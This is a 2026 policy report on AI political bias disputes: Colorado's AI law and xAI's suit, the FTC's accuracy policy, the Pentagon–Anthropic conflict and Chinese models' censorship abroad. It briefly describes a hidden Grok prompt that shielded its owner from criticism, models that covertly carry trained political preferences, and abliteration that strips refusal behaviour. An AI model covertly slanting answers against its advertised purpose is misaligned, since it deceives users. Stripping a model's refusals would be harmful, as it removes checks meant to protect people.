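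A president can't repeal a state law. Congress could override state AI laws, but the Senate had rejected a moratorium on them in July 2025, and Republicans had dropped another attempt from a defence bill days before the order. Trump therefore gave tasks to several federal agencies. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. By late April, the Commerce Department had still not published the list, according to Cooper and colleagues.

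The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). This wording left the FTC little room to conclude that no such laws exist. It also implies that a model's output is truthful until somebody alters it, although the hiring model's original shortlist could easily have been the mistaken one.

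### xAI's four arguments

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver, bringing six claims on four constitutional grounds.

xAI first argued on free speech grounds that the law would compel it to change Grok's training, system prompts and answers to suit the state. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes its charge that Colorado wanted to put its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". This argument is strongest for Grok's ordinary conversations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and a developer makes comparable choices about what a chatbot says.

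But the law's main duties concerned decisions like hiring, and courts have long treated discrimination in hiring as conduct that states may regulate. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, accepts that developers' choices about a chatbot's speech deserve protection, but argues that this protection does not cover discriminatory decisions about jobs or housing. It cites a 1973 case in which the Supreme Court let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements by sex.

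xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating companies outside its borders and burdening trade between states. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), from a free-market think tank, makes the practical case for this view. Companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model, so a strict rule in one large state can become the rule for the whole country. That is a real cost, although companies can vary a system prompt cheaply. The legal claim also faced a difficult precedent, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork from other states.

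xAI's third ground was that the law was too vague for developers to tell what it required and gave Weiser almost unlimited discretion to enforce it. Weiser hadn't yet written the detailed rules, which helped this argument. But American courts routinely apply a standard of reasonable care in negligence cases.

Finally, xAI objected to an exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It argued that the exemption let companies sort people by race without the compelling justification that the Constitution's equal protection guarantee requires.

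xAI contrasted Colorado's aims with Grok, which it said follows evidence and reason "without regard to political correctness". The company's repeated changes to Grok's political instructions make that hard to accept at face value. Its free-speech claim doesn't depend on Grok being neutral, however, and may even be stronger if Grok expresses a point of view.

The company's objections to state regulation also go beyond ideology. In December 2025 it had sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and a judge refused to block that law while the case continued. A desire for fewer regulations and lower costs would explain both lawsuits.

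### The Justice Department joins the suit

The Justice Department moved to join xAI's case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued only that the law violated equal protection. The department relied on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it join equal protection cases "of general public importance", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

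The department first argued that the law compelled discrimination. A company liable for unequal results will want to equalize them. The easiest way may be to treat people differently by race or sex, as an employer does when it replaces six men with six women to get above the 80% mark.

This is a serious objection, but if liability for unequal results amounts to compelled discrimination, federal employment law has the same defect as Colorado's. It has restricted disparate impact since a Supreme Court decision in 1971, and Congress wrote the rule into statute in 1991. A company can also often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's sex, for instance by no longer screening applicants for employment gaps.

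The department also argued that the diversity exemption authorized discrimination. The exemption is easier to challenge because it names diversity as a permitted purpose. However, an employer can widen a pool of applicants without turning anyone away, for example by advertising a job in more places.

An equal protection argument also suited the administration better than a free speech argument. If the department had argued that states can't regulate a model's answers because they are protected speech, it would have made the FTC's task harder. But the department may have chosen equal protection solely because of the provision it used to intervene.

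In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) presented the case as a fight over ideology. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its civil rights division, said laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal" and accused Colorado of advancing a "radical, far left worldview".

### Colorado backs down

Colorado's leaders had doubts about their own law. Weiser and Governor Jared Polis, both Democrats, had complained that a "state-by-state patchwork" of regulation would make it hard to build a strong technology sector. Legislators had already postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

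On the day the Justice Department intervened, Weiser joined it and xAI in asking the court to pause the proceedings. He said he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the law until the rules were finished, according to StateScoop (2026). A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

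Civil rights groups made a fuller case for such laws that summer. The ACLU described a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women, regardless of qualifications, because men searched for jobs more aggressively. It also cited a federal judge's decision to let a man sue the software company Workday for disparate impact. The man had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs that involved Workday's screening tools. A developer can check for problems like these without taking a side on immigration or the history of slavery.

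In May the legislature replaced SB 24-205 with SB 26-189, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. The original law therefore never took effect, and the court had not decided xAI's constitutional challenge to it before the repeal. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law unless the plaintiff amends it to challenge the replacement.

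xAI and the administration had by then got much of what they wanted from Colorado. The FTC went ahead anyway.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC proposed its policy statement on 1 July 2026 by a vote of 2 to 0, nearly four months after Trump's deadline. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC's argument has five steps, and *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, explains most of them in detail.

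1. AI companies lead consumers to expect the best output that current technology and resources allow. They do this through advertising, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and through the nature of the product.
2. Consumers rely on that expectation and mostly accept a model's answers without checking them.
3. A company that steers its model towards another goal, without saying so, deliberately gives consumers a worse answer than they expect. This deceives them.
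4. A state law is no excuse. Federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, so a state can't require a company to deceive its customers.
5. A company may avoid deceiving people by disclosing its model's aims. The notice must be prominent, and more so the further those aims depart from what users would expect.

The FTC excludes hallucinations, the false statements models make by accident, because they result from technical limits. It also accepts that developers balance accuracy against goals such as brevity and clarity, and that users may ask for fiction, as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes.

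Under this theory, the developer of the hiring model would deceive employers if it promised them the strongest applicants but secretly swapped six men for six weaker candidates, but not if it announced that the model limits the difference between men's and women's selection rates. If the developer removed employment gaps from the model because they don't predict performance, the shortlist would improve and the FTC should have no complaint. But an investigator often couldn't tell whether a change had made the shortlist better or worse, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

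The last two steps are also hard to reconcile. If a notice prevents deception, a developer can adjust its model to satisfy Colorado, publish the notice and comply with both governments. The laws would conflict only if Colorado banned the notice or if no notice could be clear enough. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, say in a joint comment that the proposal names no state law that requires deception. They agree that obeying a state law doesn't excuse a violation of federal law, but they point out that a policy statement lacks the force of law. The FTC could test its theory in court by bringing a case against a company, but it can't override Colorado's law by declaring it invalid.

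The FTC applied its argument to both the original and revised versions of Colorado's law. This is surprising because the revised law mainly requires disclosure, which the FTC recommends as the cure. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC is concerned that companies may make their models less accurate to avoid liability for disparate impact.

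### Where the FTC has a case

Some of the proposal is ordinary consumer protection. Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that Section 5 applies to AI products and lists companies the FTC has already pursued for false claims about AI, including DoNotPay, which advertised a robot lawyer, and Workado, which exaggerated how well its software detected AI-written text. A company that promises neutral answers and secretly tilts them isn't giving customers what it promised, whichever side the tilt favours.

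In February 2025, a hidden instruction in Grok's prompt shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, although xAI promoted Grok as a seeker of truth. The FTC could treat such a case as deception just by comparing xAI's advertising with its prompt, without deciding who spreads the most misinformation.

The proposal would also let developers build and sell models with openly progressive or conservative aims, as long as they labeled them clearly.

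### What counts as accurate

The FTC's test compares a model's answer with the best one it could have given, but often there is no single best answer. ZwillGen asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. An investigator would have to decide whether Einstein was more influential than Ford before showing that one company had suppressed accuracy.

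The FTC also cannot use an unaltered model as its yardstick, because models answer questions poorly until developers post-train them. Some of that training makes their answers more accurate. For example, developers can train out a model's tendency to give answers users want to hear, which overrides what some users want but gives them better information.

Reducing bias can also improve accuracy. Early facial recognition systems learned mostly from pictures of white men and did worse on everyone else. Developers made them accurate for more people by using broader data and making further adjustments. The FTC itself recognized this problem in 2023, when it took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It found that the company's facial recognition system had especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, and it criticized the company for failing to test the system's accuracy,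 as EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) recounts.

None of this refutes the FTC's theory for plain facts. If a developer trained a model to give a false date for a battle because the real one was politically inconvenient, anyone could call the date inaccurate without a theory of the best answer. The FTC's theory is much weaker for rankings, summaries and predictions, which include most of the answers people fight over.

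The evidence about what consumers expect is thin on both sides. In their joint comment, the digital rights groups object that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data. EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state anti-discrimination law. It cites a July 2026 poll in which 75% of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. But the poll came from a civil rights coalition, and people who want a rule don't necessarily believe that products already follow it.

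### Free speech and the government as judge of truth

The digital rights groups compare the policy to a hypothetical one in which an agency announces that newspapers promise the truth, that readers rely on this promise, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning. Most Americans would call that censorship. The comparison is weaker for a hiring model, whose customers buy a service, but it is hard to rebut for a chatbot that discusses politics.

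They also object that the FTC's examples come from one side. The proposal warns about developers who correct for what they believe are "historical injustices" and about "so-called 'equity'". A future Commission could use the same theory against chatbots that doubt vaccines or climate science, and the groups say they would oppose that just as strongly. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Moody* that the government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers biased.

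Requiring disclosure instead doesn't fully remove the problem. The government can generally make a business disclose uncontroversial facts, such as the terms of a loan. But a notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy is a disputed political claim, and a developer that thinks fairness makes its model more accurate would have to state something it considers false. The groups suggest that the government could more safely require developers to publish their system prompts, since the prompts already exist and publishing them doesn't require developers to describe their own beliefs. This would have exposed Grok's instruction about Musk, but not a slant that a developer had trained into the model.

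Criticism also came from two organizations that share the administration's dislike of state regulation and were not defending Colorado's law. The R Street Institute agreed that the growing number of state AI laws was a problem, but told the FTC to address their effect on interstate commerce without "algorithmic speech policing". The libertarian Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* (2026) noted that the FTC had used nearly the same argument in February 2026 to warn Apple News about its choice of stories.

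### Two ideas of a neutral model

Both sides say they are keeping the other's ideology out of AI. xAI and the administration accuse Colorado of building progressive views into models. The digital rights groups accuse the FTC of labelling one side of a political debate as disfavoured. The ACLU warns that a government that can interfere with developers' editorial choices will promote its own ideology.

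They can all be sincere because they have different ideas of what makes a model neutral. For the administration, a model trained on existing data is neutral until somebody adjusts it to equalize results. Civil rights groups reply that the data already reflect past discrimination, so a developer who leaves the model alone has also made a choice. In the hiring example, one side sees six men losing places they had earned, and the other sees women losing places because they had raised children. More data on job performance could show who would do the work best, but not how much an employer should care about the difference.

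The FTC's proposal reaches further than the administration's other actions on chatbots' values because it covers AI that companies sell to the public. But it does less to exclude rivals, because a company could keep a model with progressive aims if it labelled the model clearly. If the FTC's motive is consumer protection, it should demand the same label from companies whose slant the administration likes, such as xAI. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave another reason for the policy, saying it would advance Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in AI (FTC, 2026).

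The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. A later Commission could easily withdraw even a final version. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls policy statements the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

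Companies may still adjust their models to avoid an investigation. The digital rights groups cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about titles it found objectionable. The notices had no legal force, but a distributor stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court ruled that the commission's system of censorship was unconstitutional.

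## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, and the use of the word "woke" for limits on use

On 27 February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. No agency had publicly punished a developer nearly as heavily under the order against "woke AI". But the dispute was over two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and neither affected what the chatbot says about politics.

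### Hegseth's January memo

Seven weeks earlier, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Most of the memo is about speed (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he accepted that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

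A paragraph near the end bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, on the grounds that DEI has no place in the department. The next sentence separately requires models free of any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications.

Hegseth gave these demands to different officials. The department's AI office had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would test a model's answers. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language would stop a developer from forbidding lawful uses, but it wouldn't change a model's answers.

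### Two limits and an ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public gets. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

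In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records, far more than its staff could read, but a model could read them all.

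Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

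Trump issued his order the next afternoon and accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here".

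### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws against it.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
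| First ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the government, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also held that the procurement law concerns covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The government's fears became harder to believe in April, when White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, after Lin had blocked the measures.

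The majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not from its speech (headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", while her colleague Neomi Rao had described the technology as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

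The timing partly supports each court. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract terms, which favours the majority in Washington. But Amodei had already criticized such uses of AI in a January essay and a newspaper interview, and Michael complained about the publicity in his memo. Anthropic's refusal of military contract terms also can't explain why agencies with no military role were ordered to stop using Claude. Only the California case covered that order.

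*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) pointed out that Lin's judgment cancelled one designation and left the other in force. The Pentagon was moving away from Claude in any case. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by 11 September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

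On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request, Vincent reported. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

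### What "woke" referred to

People who call an AI product woke may be objecting to what the model says, what it refuses to do, or what its maker lets customers do. For example, a military analyst might want Claude's help combining the phone records and travel bookings of ten million Americans.

| Possible objection | What happens in the example | What determines it | Was it in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
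| What the model says | The analyst asks whether the programme is justified, and Claude answers | Mainly training and the system prompt | No |
| What the model refuses to do | Claude declines to write the code | Training, and filters in the commercial version | Only in a side argument |
| What the maker lets customers do | Claude writes the code, and the Pentagon breaches its terms of use | The contract | Yes |

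The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. If Amodei had accepted Hegseth's terms, the Claude already on military systems would have given the same answers and refused the same requests as before.

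In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers cited the incident repeatedly, but nothing in the record showed that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome.

The record also contains no complaint about Claude's answers on race, sex or party politics, the subjects the 2025 order on "woke AI" was written to address. Hegseth's memo had listed ideological tuning and usage limits separately, but Trump's post combined them by applying "woke" to a company's terms of service.

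The word also fits the two limits badly, since people outside the left oppose mass surveillance too. The libertarian Cato Institute and a group of retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But as a message to Trump's voters, "woke" was much easier to follow than a dispute over contract language.

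### The fear of hidden values

In court, the government's argument shifted toward the values in the model. Michael had warned in his memo that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that any change requires training a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The government offered no evidence against this. It then raised a narrower concern, that Anthropic could secretly train a future model to follow "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed.

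This concern about who controls an AI's values has some technical basis. Liu and colleagues showed that training can give a model political preferences that are hard to remove with later training. A tester who doesn't know what to look for could miss them. Anthropic also openly trains Claude on a constitution that the company wrote.

But every developer could do the same. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company. Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump shows that a developer on good terms with the administration can have the same problem. If hidden values were the main worry, the Pentagon would do better to test every supplier's models, as Hegseth's plan for objectivity benchmarks would allow.

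### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that military commanders answer to an elected president, Congress and the courts, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it for every supplier at once.

Private limits can also be hard to apply under pressure. If the Pentagon wanted Claude to search the messages of 50,000 people, some of them American, after an attack, Anthropic might consider that mass surveillance and the Pentagon might not. They could be arguing about it when the search was urgent. Michael said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for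 the military. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

Anthropic's best argument starts from the fact that a supplier may decline terms it dislikes, and the Pentagon may buy from someone else, as Hegseth said it could. The supplier also knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. "Any lawful use" may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and a court may not review a secret programme for years.

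Anthropic also objected to the size of the penalty, estimating that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. An *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argued that the First Amendment also protects Claude's safeguards, as design choices. The California court could rule without that theory because Amodei's public statements were plainly speech.

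These arguments conflict less than the two sides' language suggests. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon not to depend on Claude, but it doesn't justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its payroll office. Anthropic's right to refuse terms doesn't entitle it to a contract. Claude inside other suppliers' products is a harder problem, because the Pentagon can't remove it just by ending its own agreement with Anthropic. The government raised this in court, but Lin noted that Michael hadn't mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover such cases.

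### A fight over the last word

Only one side can have the final say over a military use of AI, which need not be true of control over a chatbot's politics. If Anthropic can forbid a use, the Pentagon can't decide on it alone, and a second copy of the software wouldn't change that. Hegseth described the dispute this way when he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

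The government's conduct also meets some of the tests for a party seeking a prize only one side can hold. It tried to exclude Anthropic from far more than its own purchases, and it turned down an orderly separation in which the Pentagon would have used other models while Anthropic kept its terms. It is less clear whether the government meets the test of being willing to accept losses to win. The Pentagon gave up a product that its own secretary had praised, but its negotiators were still close to a deal after the designation. An official who wanted to keep Anthropic's values out of the military for good would be unlikely to negotiate to keep Claude there.

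Even so, the prize was authority over how the military uses AI. Claude's answers to the public about immigration or abortion can stay the same even if the Pentagon wins every remaining appeal. Anthropic's two limits apply only to customers who accept its terms, and a win for the company wouldn't change that. The military had a separate version of Claude before the dispute began, so the Pentagon didn't need to change anyone else's chatbot to get one that suited it.

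The dispute could still affect chatbots' answers indirectly. Other developers saw a competitor lose government business after the president called it woke, and they may decide that making their chatbots more conservative is an easy way to avoid the same label. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Their concern was what engineers would dare to say, though, and Lin's order cites no case of a developer changing its chatbot's political answers because of the dispute.

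## Rivalry between states over whose values chatbots carry abroad

Governments also worry about chatbots from other countries. Developers worldwide build on models that Chinese companies trained under Chinese rules and gave away. The US government has responded by testing those models and promoting American ones. Smaller states have mostly objected to particular answers or built their own models.

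### How a Chinese rule reaches foreign users

To pass China's official test, companies have to train the required restrictions into the model itself. Those restrictions can reach a user abroad in four steps.

1. The company publishes the model's trained parameters, often on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.
2. A foreign developer, say a travel company, downloads the model and runs it on its own servers. No data has to go to China, and nobody there can alter the copy, but the restrictions come with the parameters.
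3. The travel company fine-tunes the model on conversations about bookings and refunds. This training contains little politics, so most of the model's political answers probably stay as they were.
4. The travel company offers the chatbot under its own brand. The licences don't oblige it to name the original model, according to Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded.

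Ozerov found that some models, while doing routine tasks, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Routine tasks matter because few customers will ask a travel chatbot about the Tiananmen protests, but some will want an itinerary for Taipei. OpenAI's latest image model also used the Chinese terms, so a user can't avoid the problem just by choosing an American product.

The restrictions, written to protect China's image, can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked models about human rights, political opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek did so in about a quarter. Some answers left out the country in question. This happened regardless of the country's relations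 with China.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Downloads of Chinese models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025, and by March 2026 the gap exceeded 400 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face (2026). Alibaba's Qwen family leads, with about 2.045 billion Hugging Face downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion includes downloads from other websites, including a Chinese one.

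Many of these copies become the basis of other models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with around 200 more appearing every day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba puts the number above 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one automated system can download the same model many times and some copies are never used. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, are closer to actual use. *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* (Open Source For You, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of OpenRouter's 69 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, which is almost half. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good price, and its figures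 exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

Price also explains much of the demand. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025). CBS News lists Uber as another user. Neither company has an obvious interest in Chinese political values, and most of their customers' questions won't involve those values.

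### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Most of the tests measured skills, cost and security, but one used what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called "politically sensitive questions". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

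A ratio alone gives little indication of how often a user would notice. A fourfold difference could mean that DeepSeek's models repeated 4% of the narratives and the American models 1%, or that the rates were 40% and 10%.

CAISI gave actual rates that December, when it published its November test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The test used a larger set of questions, in four languages. CAISI scored each answer by the percentage of the question's Party talking points it agreed with, so an answer that agreed with one of five scored 20%, and then averaged the scores over all the questions. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI described it as "minimally censored" in Spanish and Arabic.

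So the political risk to someone who uses Kimi in Spanish looked small on this test. CEIAS's figure of a third may be consistent with this result, because CEIAS counted answers that switched to official messaging, whereas CAISI counted how many of the talking points an answer contained. An answer that repeats one talking point out of ten could count fully in CEIAS's measure but score only 10% in CAISI's.

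CAISI has published much less about politics since then.

| Published | Model | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Four times as many misleading official narratives as US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | About 26% of talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None among the key findings |
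| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with the UK's AI Security Institute | None; the test covered only cyberattack skills |

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and asked why two of CAISI's leaders had left within months. The centre's new name replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and its remit still includes "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

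An article in Just Security claims CAISI has found that Chinese models align more closely with the Communist Party with every new release. CAISI's December comparison doesn't support that. Kimi K2 Thinking was newer than DeepSeek's R1-0528, but its score for Party alignment was about the same in Chinese and lower in English.

American models also absorb some of Beijing's views, because they are trained on text that governments control. Waight and co-authors (2026) audited models in many languages and found that answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Osmonbekov (2026), for example, reported in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

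The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants the FTC to treat this as a consumer protection problem. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) proposes that companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversary's state media. Companies could do this fairly easily for web pages that a chatbot looks up and cites. It would be much harder for training text, since developers usually can't trace an answer to particular documents.

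### How well retraining removes the restrictions

Foreign users who dislike an open-weight model's political answers can retrain it. How well this works depends on which part of the behaviour they want to remove.

Refusals are the easiest restriction to remove from a model. Soon after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released "abliterated" versions of its model, in which they had suppressed the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. The altered models answered questions about Tiananmen, but testers still found official framing in the answers, according to Colville and colleagues. This makes sense, because removing a refusal doesn't supply the facts or the point of view that training left out.

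The American search company Perplexity went further in February 2025 with R1 1776, its version of DeepSeek's R1. It retrained the model on factual answers to tens of thousands of questions about roughly 300 topics that China censors. This method can change what a model answers as well as whether it answers. But developers have to choose the topics in advance and might not think to include a question about ethnic minorities in Peru.

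The China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese models, and found official guidance in models from all ten. Its own analysts judged what counted as guidance, and its definition included subtle framing of religion and culture, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect was.

A newer experiment, however, suggests that censorship in Chinese models can be undone. The American company CTGT trained a separate model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. It then compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. Asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model said there was no evidence that they existed. The new model said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type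 facilities". Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, treats this as a sign that Chinese models may be less of a threat than officials fear.

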